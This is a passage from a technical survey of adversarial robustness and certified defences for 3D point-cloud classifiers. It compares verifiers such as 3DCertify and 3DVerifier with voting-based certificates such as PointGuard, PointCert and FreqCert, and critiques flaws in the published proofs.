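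Chen and colleagues also tested outlier removal against four of these five attacks, but got very different results. Both groups used DGCNN on ModelNet40. The table gives Chen and colleagues' attack success rates as the share of objects that survived.

| Attack | Survived, Chen and colleagues | Accuracy, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 2.6% | 58.7% |
| GSDA | 2.8% | 75.5% |
| SI-Adv | 3.6% | 61.8% |
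| HiT-Adv | 5.7% | 64.6% |

The simplest explanation is that Chen and colleagues ran the attacks through the filter, but their description leaves this unclear, and the filter settings may also have differed. Either way, outlier removal can appear fairly effective or nearly useless against the same attack, even with the same network design and dataset. Chen and colleagues also report that SubAttack defeated DUP-Net on 83.9% of the ModelNet40 objects.

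An adaptive test of PWAVEP could start from the method that worked on DUP-Net. The attacker would fix the lists of deleted and smoothed points for one step, compute the gradient through the smoothing, and update the lists before the next step. Another test could use broad, smooth changes. PWAVEP's smoothing is based on the assumption that attackers prefer fine, jagged shifts because these are harder to notice. AOF, an attack in the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, makes broad, smooth changes, but it was not among the five attacks tested on PWAVEP.

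*APC* (2026) introduces a purifier that learns from pairs of clean and attacked clouds how to move each point back. It reports robustness to both seen and unseen attacks, where unseen means absent from the training data. Robustness to unseen attacks does not imply robustness to adaptive attacks, which exploit the finished purifier. The guarantees of certified defences cover every attack within the stated budget, including adaptive ones.

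## Proving that no small change can alter the answer

An attack tests one altered cloud at a time, but infinitely many are possible even if points can move only slightly. A verifier is a program that covers all of them in one calculation. If the calculation succeeds, it gives a certified lower bound on robustness for that input. The main technique is linear relaxation, which *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* applied to point clouds in 2021 with a verifier called 3DCertify.

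### Bounding all permitted inputs at once

Linear relaxation has three steps.

1. Enclose every permitted version of the input in a simple region.
2. Carry an upper and a lower bound for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. Each bound is a linear formula in the neuron's inputs.
3. Check that the correct class beats every other class everywhere in the region.

Suppose a coordinate x is 0.5 and can move by up to 0.1, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network's score for "chair" is 2x and its score for "table" is x + 0.3. A verifier that keeps only the limits of each score gets 0.8 to 1.2 for "chair" and 0.7 to 0.9 for "table". The ranges overlap, so the proof fails. A verifier that keeps each score as a linear formula in x can subtract one from the other and get x − 0.3, which is never below 0.1, so "chair" always has the higher score.

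The bounds stop being exact at the network's ReLUs, because the graph of a ReLU bends at zero. If a ReLU's input x ranges from −1 to 3, its output lies between the lines y = x and y = 0.75x + 0.75. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the bounds allow any value from 0 to 0.75. Every ReLU whose input can change sign adds slack like this.

Proofs remain valid despite the slack because the bounds still contain every possible output. But the slack can stop the verifier from proving that a robust object is robust, so a failed proof leaves open whether a harmful change exists. Exact verifiers avoid the slack by treating the two sides of each bend separately, but the number of cases grows too fast for point-cloud networks.

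### Rotation about one axis

When an object turns by an angle θ about the vertical axis, the first coordinate of a point (x, y, z) becomes x cos θ − y sin θ. This is not linear in θ, so 3DCertify uses a Taylor approximation. For a range of angles centred on zero,

x cos θ − y sin θ = x − yθ + R, where R = ½ (y sin ξ − x cos ξ) θ²

for some ξ between 0 and θ. The part x − yθ is linear. To bound the error R, the verifier inserts the whole range of θ and ξ and takes the most extreme results.

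For the point (1, 1, 1) and a range of ±90°, R lies between −2.47 and 1.23. This band is 3.7 wide, although the true coordinate stays between −1 and 1.41, so the bounds are nearly useless. For a range of ±1°, R lies between −0.00016 and 0, while the coordinate moves by about 0.017. The error shrinks with the square of the angle, so splitting a large range into small pieces and proving each piece separately gives tighter bounds.

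3DCertify used 2° pieces for each axis. The table shows the share of correctly classified ModelNet40 objects that 3DCertify certified for a PointNet with 64 points per object. The interval method keeps only the lower and upper limits of each coordinate.

| Axes of rotation | Range | Pieces | Intervals | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | ±60° | 60 | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| Two | ±10° | 100 | 3.3% | 73.9% |
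| All three | ±5° | 125 | 0.0% | 58.7% |

Intervals do badly because they let every coordinate move independently, whereas a rotation moves all points together. Linear bounds in θ preserve that connection.

The 95.7% is 88 out of 92 objects, the 92 being those the network classified correctly in a random sample of 100. With so few objects, the true share could be between about 89% and 98%. The network had an advantage on this task because standard data preparation turns each object by a random angle about the vertical axis. Splitting doesn't scale to large turns about all three axes, since ±60° would take 216,000 pieces.

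The method also works for networks that label each point with the part of the object it belongs to, such as a wing or a chair leg. For rotations of ±10° about the vertical axis, 3DCertify proved that 95.6% of the correctly labelled points keep their labels.

### Bounding the maximum of two features

PointNet's max pooling needs its own bounds. For example, if y = max(x₁, x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0 and 1, either input can be the larger one. If x₁ could not exceed −0.1, x₂ would always be larger and y = x₂ would be exact.

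The lower bound is easy, because the maximum is never below x₂. For the upper bound, DeepPoly, an earlier verifier designed for image networks, uses the largest possible value, which is 1. 3DCertify instead considers the case where x₁ is larger and the case where x₂ is larger, and computes the smallest convex region that contains both. This gives two sloping upper bounds:

y ≤ 0.2 + 0.2x₁ + x₂ and y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂

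Their highest values are 1.25 and 1, so 3DCertify keeps the second.

| x₂ | Lower bound | Upper bound, DeepPoly | Upper bound, 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average gap between the upper and lower bounds falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The slope matters more than the gap because it preserves y's dependence on x₂ and, through x₂, on the original coordinates.

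The amount of computation needed to find the convex region grows exponentially with the number of inputs. 3DCertify therefore splits the points into groups of up to ten, bounds the maximum of each group, and then bounds the maximum of the results in the same way.

### Why a thousand points loosen the bounds

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace the convex region with a formula. Let xᵢ be the input with the highest upper limit uᵢ, let lᵢ be its lower limit, and let uⱼ be the second-highest upper limit. Unless xᵢ is certain to be the largest input, the bound is

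y ≤ uⱼ + (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − uⱼ) / (uᵢ − lᵢ)

In the example above, this again gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂. If x₁ could reach 0.95 instead of 0.25, the bound would be 0.95 + 0.05x₂, which is almost flat. Such near-ties are common in a cloud of 1,024 points, since neighbouring points have similar features. A flat bound no longer depends on how the object moved. The analysis of the layers after pooling must then allow for many features reaching their highest values together, even if no single movement could cause that.

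The next table shows how the share of certified objects falls as the clouds get larger. The rotations are ±3° about the vertical axis, without splitting, and the shifts move each coordinate by up to 0.005.

| Points | Rotation, DeepPoly | Rotation, 3DCertify | Shifts, 3DCertify | Shifts, Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 47.7% |
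| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% | 11.4% | 14.8% |
| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% | – | – |

Each row uses a separately trained network, so the larger networks could really be less robust. But loose bounds account for at least part of the decline, because with 1,024 points, better pooling bounds raised the share from 28.1% to 37.1% without any change to the network.

Splitting provides stronger evidence that a proof can fail even when no rotation in the range changes the answer. For rotations about all three axes, 3DCertify certified only 8.7% of the 64-point objects at ±1.5°, apparently without splitting, but 58.7% at ±5° with splitting. Any object certified at ±5° is also robust at ±1.5°, so about half of the objects had failed the ±1.5° test only because the bounds were too loose.

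Using small groups doesn't seem to be the main problem. Groups of 4, 8 and 12 points all gave the same 93.5% on clouds of 64 points, though the time per object rose from 56 to 119 seconds.

Testing could explain the remaining failures at ±3° without better bounds. Because only one angle varies, a tester could run the network at thousands of angles in that range. Any error would show that the object is vulnerable, while finding no errors would suggest that the proof is loose.

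### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Rotation is easier to verify because one angle determines where every point goes. When all points can shift independently, a 64-point cloud has 192 coordinates that vary, and splitting their ranges into smaller pieces to check separately is infeasible. 3DCertify could not certify any object for an ordinarily trained PointNet when every coordinate could move by up to 0.01.

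A shift of 0.01 is small. The preparation step scales each cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1, so for a four-metre car the shift is about the size of the KITTI scanner's distance error.

Provable training uses the bounds in the training loss. For each training object, interval bound propagation computes the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take within the budget. The loss then uses the worst case, in which the correct class has its lowest score and every other class has its highest. The network learns weights that keep these ranges narrow.

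The table compares three ways of training a PointNet with max pooling and 64 points. The certified share covers only correctly classified objects, so the last column shows that share multiplied by the accuracy, which is the certified accuracy over all test objects.

| Training | Accuracy | Certified share | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, one gradient step | 84.4% | 22.2% | about 19% |
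| Provable | 77.6% | 91.4% | about 71% |

Provable training lowers ordinary accuracy by 8 percentage points, but about 71% of all objects then keep the correct label under every shift within the budget. Leaving out the misclassified objects would overstate the guarantee by 20 points.

The 0% for ordinary training may be close to the network's true robustness. At the same budget of 0.01, a PGD attack by Sun and colleagues reduced an undefended PointNet to 7.1% accuracy. Their network and point clouds differed from those in the 3DCertify tests, but the comparison suggests that provable training makes networks more robust, not just easier to verify.

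Provable training also largely overcomes the problem with large point clouds. A provably trained PointNet classified 77.4% of 2,048-point clouds correctly, and 94.9% of those correct answers were certified, giving a certified accuracy of about 73%.

Average pooling also makes proofs easier, because an average is linear and needs no relaxation. With adversarial training, the certified share for 256 points was 43.7% with average pooling and 3.2% with max pooling. But average pooling lowered ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points, and with provable training its certified share was lower, at 76.7% compared with 84.7% for max pooling.

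### Verifying the alignment network

3DCertify leaves out the T-Net, a sub-network of the original PointNet that computes a matrix from the whole point cloud. PointNet multiplies the coordinates of every point by this matrix to turn the object into a standard position before computing features. Moving the points changes both the coordinates and the matrix, so a verifier that includes the T-Net has to bound products of two uncertain numbers.

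Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) solved this in a verifier called 3DVerifier, using bounds developed for the attention layers of language models. Suppose a coordinate p lies between 1 and 2, and a matrix entry q lies between 0 and 1. Neither p − 1, q nor 1 − q can be negative, so (p − 1)q and (p − 1)(1 − q) can't be negative either. Multiplying these out gives

q ≤ pq ≤ p + q − 1

Both limits are linear. At p = 1.5 and q = 0.5, the true product is 0.75 and the bounds are 0.5 and 1.

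To save time, 3DVerifier expresses the result directly in terms of the original coordinates. It can then trace the bounds of later layers back to the multiplication and from there to the input, skipping the layers in between, so the T-Net adds little to the running time. In Mu and colleagues' training runs, a 13-layer PointNet reached 81.3% accuracy with alignment and 74.1% without it. Qi and colleagues had found a much smaller benefit, about two percentage points, in the original PointNet.

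3DVerifier is also faster on networks that both tools can handle. It searches for the largest budget it can certify by raising or lowering the budget up to ten times. One such step on a nine-layer network with 64 points took 8 seconds, compared with 51 for 3DCertify. With 512 points, 3DCertify stopped after a few objects. In a separate run on ten objects, 3DCertify took 487 seconds per step and 3DVerifier took 58.

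3DVerifier can limit changes to a point cloud by their ℓ₁ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or ℓ₂ norm, as well as by the largest coordinate change (ℓ∞). Mu and colleagues define these limits for each point separately, but their results fit only a limit on the whole cloud. For one network, successful attacks averaged 0.0201 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.2366 in the ℓ₂ norm. A single point's ℓ₂ shift can be at most √3 times its largest coordinate change, so 0.2366 makes sense only as a combined distance over many points.

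### The measured gap between proof and attack

Mu and colleagues ran both 3DVerifier and attacks on PointNets without the T-Net. Their results show how closely current methods bracket the smallest change that alters the answer. The table gives average largest shifts for networks with max pooling, and the attack column uses the more successful of the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks.

| Points | Layers | Certified, 3DCertify | Certified, 3DVerifier | Smallest average attack | Attack ÷ 3DVerifier |
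|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 0.0079 | 0.0137 | 0.0222 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 9 | 0.0036 | 0.0051 | 0.0201 | 3.9 |
| 512 | 5 | 0.0070 | 0.0108 | 0.0243 | 2.3 |
| 512 | 9 | – | 0.0048 | 0.0153 | 3.2 |
| 1,024 | 5 | 0.0085 | 0.0135 | 0.0345 | 2.6 |

For the nine-layer network with 64 points, the smallest change that alters the answer should average between 0.0051, the proven lower bound, and 0.0201, the attack's estimate. The estimate is nearly four times the bound, and the data don't show how much of that gap comes from the proof understating robustness and how much from the attack overstating it. Depth seems to widen the gap more than the number of points does, because each extra layer makes the proven bound looser.

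The gaps are much wider for other norms. For the same network, the certified ℓ₂ distance was 0.0209 and the better attack needed 0.1587, a factor of 7.6. For ℓ₁, the figures were 0.0288 and 2.8055, a factor of 97, which leaves the estimate too uncertain to be of much use for comparing networks.

### A certified radius larger than a successful attack

These brackets are only as good as the proofs behind them, and there are two reasons to check 3DVerifier's.

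The published formula for max pooling can give an upper bound that is too low. When no input is certain to be the largest, the formula uses the input with the highest upper limit as an upper bound on the maximum. In the two-input example, that means y ≤ x₂. But at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, the maximum is 0.25 and the formula's upper bound is 0. If the software uses the formula as printed, its results for max pooling aren't guarantees.

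The formula may only be a mistake in the write-up. The formula can't explain all of 3DVerifier's advantage, because 3DVerifier's certified shifts were also 29% and 53% larger than 3DCertify's on the 64-point networks with average pooling. A cautious reader can use 3DCertify's figure of 0.0036 for the nine-layer network, which makes the gap to the attack 5.6 instead of 3.9.

The other reason is a contradiction in the results for networks with a T-Net. For a five-layer network with average pooling and 64 points, Mu and colleagues list a smallest certified radius of 0.021 and a smallest attack distance of 0.01, both measured by the largest shift. If the certified radius is right, no shift up to 0.021 can change the class of any tested object, yet the attack reportedly changed one object's class at 0.01. Both results can't be true of the same objects, and Mu and colleagues state that they used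 the same random sample in all experiments.

Rounding doesn't remove the conflict. The attack distances in that table appear to be cut off after the second decimal, but even 0.019 would be below 0.021.

The averages in the same row are also hard to believe. The certified average is 0.341, 28 times the 0.0122 for a similar network without the T-Net. If the clouds fit a sphere of radius 1, a shift of 0.341 in every coordinate would move each point by more than half the radius and wreck most shapes. The conflict may have arisen because the networks used differently scaled data, the attack ran on other objects, the table contains a misprint, or the bounds are faulty.

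The attacks on these networks need checking too. Mu and colleagues left out PGD because it succeeded less than 10% of the time, but Sun and colleagues found it highly effective against PointNet. Until someone resolves these problems, the results for networks with a T-Net can't support a claim about robustness in either direction.

Running the network on the attacked cloud would settle the contradiction. If the cloud lies within the certified radius and the class changes, the certificate is wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule for verifiers that disagree, with a valid counterexample overriding any claimed proof. A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10.

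Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but networks run with limited precision, so the result for a case very close to the boundary can depend on the software. The competition's 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample to lie strictly within the permitted region, and they fix the software that computes the network's output. A published certificate for a point cloud should likewise state the software and precision used.

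### Newer networks and object detectors

The 3D proofs above are for small classifiers based on PointNet. General verifiers now handle much larger and more varied networks. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, supports max pooling and transformers, and one of the benchmarks is an image network with 138 million parameters. But that network pools over small windows rather than over a thousand points at once. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible.

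Voxel networks need three-dimensional filters. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a verifier that handles such filters, which they tested on a classifier for four-frame videos of handwritten digits. It certified seven of ten videos when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, and the other three results were inconclusive. VoxNet has the same kinds of layers, so the method could in principle apply to it, but memory and time grow with input size, and VoxNet's grid has 32,768 cells. Deleting an occupied cell also changes its value from 1 to 0, which is far more than 3/255. NNV3 doesn't yet support attention, which rules out networks such as Point Cloud Transformer.

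Object detectors are even harder to verify, because they have to find objects in a scene before classifying them. For a small image detector, Tumlin and colleagues replaced the proof with a statistical guarantee based on 9,230 random samples. With 99.9% confidence, a new random input from the same distribution gives an output within the computed region at least 99.9% of the time. Like random removal, this doesn't rule out an adversarial example, since an attacker can look for the remaining 0.1%.

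*COMMIT* (2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner. It aims to guarantee that the system still finds a vehicle when the vehicle turns or shifts within set limits, and that the predicted box overlaps the true one by a required amount. Like the rotation proofs, it covers movements of a whole object, not independent errors in each point. For detectors that use only laser scans, even studies based on attacks are rare. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found very few, all limited to older models.

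### Moved points and missing points

None of these point-cloud proofs covers the deletion of up to a set number of points, the change that Wicker and Kwiatkowska studied. 3DCertify and 3DVerifier both assume a fixed number of points and limit how far each one can move.

A guarantee for shifts also covers a few deletions. In a PointNet with max pooling, moving a point exactly onto a remaining one has the same effect as deleting it. So if a network is certified for shifts of up to 0.01 in each coordinate, deleting points that have a remaining neighbour within that range cannot change its answer. Ordinary clouds are too sparse for this to help much. If 2,048 points lie at random on a sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.04.

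Linear relaxation could also handle deletion directly. If an attacker can remove k points, each pooled feature lies between its largest and (k + 1)-th largest values across the points in the original cloud. A verifier could start from these ranges and propagate bounds through the rest of the network.

The five-point cloud from the earlier sections shows how loose this would be. With one deletion allowed, the three pooled features lie between 0.5 and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and 0.5 and 0.6. These ranges guarantee only that the sum is at least 1.7, but it actually never falls below 1.9, because no single point supplies all three maxima. If the network answered "chair" for sums above 1.8, the proof would fail even though no single deletion could change the answer. A T-Net would complicate the proof further, since deleting one point could change the features of all the others.

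Published guarantees for deletion combine votes from many parts of the cloud. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) points out that existing voting methods cover added and deleted points but not small shifts of every point, and it proposes a certificate for the total shift instead. A system that must handle both missing points and measurement errors therefore needs more than one kind of guarantee. Even then, two separate certificates don't cover an input with both faults at once.

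## Guarantees from voting over random parts of the input

The verifiers described so far bound the output of one fixed network, and their bounds loosen as the network gets deeper. Voting methods, known as randomised smoothing, change the classifier instead. They run the network on many randomly altered copies of the input, return the most common answer, and derive a guarantee from the size of the majority. The proof uses only the network's votes, so the network can have any design. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the black-box property.

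The standard version adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate. *Position* (2025), which argues that such certificates do not yet make a model secure, gives the certified distance as

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower limit on the winning class's share of the votes, and p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and "chair" beats "table" by 90% to 10%, r is 0.64, and no total shift (ℓ₂) smaller than that can change the majority.

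This works only if the number of points stays the same, so it can't cover missing points. PointGuard, published in 2021, replaces the noise with random sampling and covers modified, added and deleted points.

### How PointGuard counts votes

PointGuard draws random subsets of k points from the cloud, usually with k = 16, and the network classifies each subset. An altered point can affect only the subsets that contain it.

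Suppose an attacker modifies 30 of 2,048 points. The share of 16-point subsets that contain none of the 30 is

C(2018, 16) / C(2048, 16) ≈ 0.79

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. The other 21% of the subsets could vote differently. At worst, they all voted for the correct class before and all vote for the runner-up now, so one side loses 21 percentage points and the other gains 21. The correct class is therefore safe if it led by more than 42 points. In a cloud of 1,024 points, only 62% of the subsets would escape, and the lead would have to exceed 76 points.

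This count gives the same condition as *PointGuard*'s formula for modification. The paper also proves that no stronger guarantee is possible without assumptions about the network, because some network would produce the worst possible votes.

Deletion is easier to withstand. Deleting 30 points removes 21% of the subsets and creates no new ones, so the runner-up gains no votes and a lead of 21 percentage points is enough. Adding 30 points keeps every existing subset but increases the total by 26%, and the new subsets might all vote for the runner-up.

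The table gives the lead that the correct class needs in a cloud of 2,048 points, in percentage points.

| Points altered | Modified | Added | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 | 26 | 21 |
| 50 | 66 | 47 | 33 |
| 100 | impossible | impossible | 55 |
| 150 | impossible | impossible | 71 |

Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 86 modifications or 90 additions, but it certifies about 630 deletions.

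### Estimating the votes

A cloud of 2,048 points has about 4 × 10³⁹ subsets of 16, so PointGuard classifies a random sample of 10,000. From the results, it computes a lower limit for the winner's share of all subsets and an upper limit for the runner-up's, using the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for binomial counts. All the limits hold at once with a probability of at least 99.99%.

For example, if the network labels 8,500 of 10,000 sampled subsets "chair" and 1,000 "table", the observed lead is 75 percentage points, but only about 72 count towards the certificate. If the limits overlap, PointGuard abstains.

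Zhang and colleagues object that a certificate with any chance of error is inadequate for systems that classify point clouds continuously. At 99.99% confidence, an object classified ten times a second could receive a wrong certificate about every 17 minutes. But reducing the chance of error to one in a billion would lower the certified lead in the example only slightly, from 72 points to about 70.

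The guarantee covers the vote over all subsets, but the running system uses only a sample of them. If an attack reduces the winning class's lead in the full vote to almost nothing without reversing it, the certificate still holds, but a new sample may produce a tie, an abstention or the wrong answer.

### Modified and deleted points on ModelNet40

*PointGuard* reports a certified accuracy of 69.7% on ModelNet40 with 30 modified points. An ordinary PointNet had 0% accuracy under an attack limited to the same number of points.

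Gaussian smoothing also had a certified accuracy of 0%, but this follows from how the test converts distances into numbers of points. A modified point can move anywhere in the cube that contains the cloud, as far as 3.46 from where it started. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 votes, even a unanimous result certifies a total shift of only about 1.5, which is too little to cover one such point. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how well Gaussian smoothing handles small shifts, which it is designed for.

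The deletion results match adversarial occlusion most closely because they cover every possible choice of deleted points. The table compares them with the accuracy of DUP-Net, the filter-based defence, under one deletion attack.

| Points deleted | Certified accuracy, PointGuard | Accuracy under attack, DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

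DUP-Net's figures are upper bounds, and an attack designed for it might lower them. PointGuard's are lower bounds, yet they are only three to four percentage points below DUP-Net's. At 150 deletions, certification requires a lead of about 71 percentage points in the vote, so random sets of 16 points must have identified more than half of the objects by at least that margin.

The certificates don't cover the larger budgets at which ISO had most of its effect. Deleting a quarter of a 2,048-point cloud leaves less than 1% of the subsets intact, so the correct class would need a lead of 99 percentage points.

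### What the vote costs

Without an attack, PointGuard's certified accuracy is slightly lower than the ordinary accuracy of an undefended network. Using smaller subsets lowers certified accuracy further, but it then falls more slowly as the attacker's budget grows. The network needs to be trained on small subsets, because voting with a network trained on full clouds gives much worse results.

The loss may be concentrated in particular objects. Suppose two classes differ only in a handle that holds 2% of the points. A random subset of 16 points misses the handle 72% of the time, so most voters can't distinguish the classes, however accurate the network is on full clouds. Such a loss would barely change average accuracy if few classes depend on small parts. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists shrinking decision boundaries, a related problem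 with smoothing, as unsolved.

Each decision takes 10,000 runs of the network instead of one. Each run handles only 16 points, so the total is 160,000 points, about 78 times as many as in a single run on the full cloud.

### PointCert and fixed groups

PointCert, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on chance. It uses the hash function MD5 to convert each point's coordinates into a large number. The number looks random but is always the same for the same coordinates, and it determines which of 400 groups the point joins. The network classifies every group that isn't empty, and PointCert chooses the final label by majority vote.

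Because the groups don't overlap, adding or deleting a point changes only one of them. Modifying a point can change two, since its new coordinates may put it in another group. Each changed group can take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up. Leaving aside ties, the number of altered points that the vote can withstand is

t = ⌊ lead / 2τ ⌋

where the lead is a number of groups, τ is 1 for addition or deletion and 2 for modification, and the brackets mean rounding down. If 300 groups vote "chair" and 60 vote "table", the lead is 240. The answer then survives any 120 deletions or any 60 modifications. An attacker who knows the hash function can choose which groups to damage, but the formula already assumes the worst choice.

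Zhang and colleagues tested PointCert on ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, with a PointNet trained on small groups.

| Change | Budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Modified points | 50 | 79% |
| Modified points | more than 100 | 0% |
| Added or deleted points | 100 | 79% |
| Added or deleted points | more than 200 | 0% |

The two 79% figures are the same result because 50 modifications and 100 deletions both require a lead of 200 groups. The zeros occur because there are only 400 groups.

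These budgets are small as a share of the point cloud. Deleting 100 points removes 1% of a 10,000-point cloud, while PointGuard certified 53.5% of objects with 7.3% of the points deleted.

PointGuard scored 0% in the same comparison at 50 modified points, but Zhang and colleagues had set its subsets to 256 points so that both methods would be about equally accurate without an attack. At least one of the 50 modified points appears in 73% of subsets that large, so no lead in the vote could be big enough to guarantee the result. With 16-point subsets, a lead of just over 15 percentage points would be enough. Zhang and colleagues confirm that very small subsets tolerate more modified points, but report that they are much less accurate without an attack. That loss is surprising, since PointCert's groups average only 25 points.

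PointCert takes up to 0.51 seconds per cloud. A scanner that turns ten times a second would complete about five turns in that time, and a street scene usually contains several objects. The guarantee also fails if every point moves slightly. A shift of one millimetre changes all the coordinates, so MD5 regroups the whole cloud and every point counts as modified.

### FreqCert and small shifts of every point

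*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, released in November 2025, proposes FreqCert, a voting method for small shifts. It turns the cloud into a graph by linking each point to its nearest neighbours. A graph Fourier transform then describes the shape as a sum of basic patterns, from ones that vary slowly across the object to ones that change sharply between neighbours.

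FreqCert keeps the 128 smoothest patterns and finds the one that is strongest at each point. It divides the patterns into 32 bands and draws 128 points for each band, favouring points whose strongest pattern lies near the middle of the band. The network classifies each of the 32 overlapping groups, and a majority vote decides the final label. The reasoning is that a small shift should rarely change a point's strongest pattern, so the groups should stay nearly the same.

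On ModelNet40, the reported certified accuracy drops sharply near a total shift of 0.10 and reaches zero at about 0.12. It reaches zero at about 0.08 with 256 points per group and at about 0.14 with 32. A total shift of 0.12 is small. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, it moves each point by less than 0.004, which is under half of the KITTI scanner's distance error on a four-metre car.

The proof does not support calling these figures certified. It is meant to show that each point stays in its group, and that each group's vote therefore stays the same. But the points inside the groups have moved, so the network receives different coordinates, and the proof does not rule out that it gives a different answer.

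The calculations contain errors too. One step relies on 2x + x² being smaller than x/2, which is false for every positive x. With 128 patterns, the final formula gives a radius 64 times larger than the proof's condition for each point allows. If the experiments used the printed formula, correcting that error alone would reduce the radius from 0.12 to about 0.002. The paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, but its results are not lower bounds on robustness until someone repairs the proof.

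The comparison with Gaussian smoothing is also doubtful. In FreqCert's evaluation, smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified almost nothing, and nothing beyond a total shift of 0.02. In the *PointGuard* experiments, smoothing with the same σ was about as accurate as PointGuard when there was no attack. The results may differ because the networks had different amounts of training on noisy clouds. The smoothing guarantee treats everything between the input and the vote as part of the classifier, so it still holds when small shifts change which points are neighbours, contrary to the claim in the FreqCert paper. Gaussian smoothing therefore remains the sounder choice for small shifts of a fixed number of points.

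### Voting over rotations and other deformations

*3DeformRS* (2022) rotates or deforms the whole object by random amounts and uses the votes to certify a range of angles or deformations. In tests with 3° rotations, it did not certify less as point clouds grew towards 1,024 points, whereas linear relaxation did.

Guarantees are simplest for transformations where two in a row equal a single one of the same kind. A turn of 10° followed by one of 5° is a turn of 15°, so an attacker's turn shifts the distribution of random angles. Tapering, which narrows an object towards one end, doesn't combine this way, so *TPC* (2022) collects votes at many closely spaced strengths of tapering and bounds how much the object can change between them. For twists of up to 20° in either direction, *TPC* raised certified accuracy from 20.3%, the best earlier result, to 83.8%.

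In some 3D tasks, such as predicting the forces on a molecule's atoms, the answer should rotate with the object. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) shows that smoothing can provide guarantees for these tasks too, but only if the noise and the way of combining the answers preserve that symmetry.

### The certificate covers the vote, not the network

None of these certificates gives a lower bound on the robustness of the network inside the vote. PointGuard doesn't use PointNet's prediction on the full cloud, and that prediction could change after a single deletion even when the vote withstands 60. The 69.7% therefore doesn't show how robust a PointNet deployed without the vote is, even one with the same weights.

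An upper bound on the vote's robustness has to come from an attack on the vote itself. When Zhang and colleagues ran such attacks, PointGuard kept more accuracy than PointCert under deletion. PointGuard's subsets always contain k points, even after thousands of deletions, while PointCert's groups shrink.

An operator who already runs a PointNet can get a guarantee only by classifying each object by a vote over predictions on small groups of its points. Retraining the network on such groups certified the most objects. For operators who can't retrain, Zhang and colleagues added a second network that reconstructs a full cloud from each group before the PointNet classifies it. This certified more objects than running the original PointNet on the groups directly.

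### Dense and sparse scans

Whether a few dozen certified points are useful depends on how many points the object has. A lead of 42.2 percentage points for the correct class is just enough to certify 30 modified points in a 2,048-point cloud. The next table shows how many modified points the same lead would certify, using 16-point subsets, for objects with other numbers of points. The averages for driving data come from *MDT3D* (2023), a paper on training detectors with several datasets, including Waymo's and nuScenes.

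| Object | Points | Modified | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ModelNet40 cloud | 10,000 | 146 | 336 |
| Standard ModelNet40 cloud | 2,048 | 30 | 68 |
| Average Waymo car | 530 | 7 | 17 |
| Average KITTI car | 253 | 3 | 8 |
| Average nuScenes car | 108 | 1 | 3 |
| Average nuScenes pedestrian | 12 | – | – |

The certificate covers a roughly constant share of the cloud, about 1.5% of points for modification and 3% for deletion, so it covers fewer points when the object has fewer. The average nuScenes pedestrian has too few points to fill even one subset. Real sparse objects would probably also have smaller vote leads than the table assumes, because their points cover only the side that faces the scanner.

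In dense clouds, these guarantees can cover deletions that change a network's prediction. The network's label for the man in the winter coat changed to "plant" after 32 of the cloud's 2,048 points were deleted. A PointGuard vote with a lead of 23 percentage points would have kept the same winner after any 32 deletions.

These guarantees are far too small to cover deliberate attacks on a car's laser scanner. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) benchmark such attacks. They simulate attackers who inject 100 to 1,000 points, and cite hardware that can inject thousands. The injected points form phantom vehicles on empty road, and a certificate for the class of a real object doesn't apply to these. Their removal attacks delete 90–100% of the points in a sector around the target, which could leave no points to vote on.

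## From benchmark objects to real sensors

Nearly all the results so far come from classifiers that receive one centred object with nothing around it. A scanner on a car records only the side of an object that faces it, and distant objects return very few points. The networks that process its scans are usually detectors, which have to find the objects in a scene, draw a box around each one and label it. They receive 10 or 20 scans a second, often together with camera images or radar data.

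### What counts as an error in a detector

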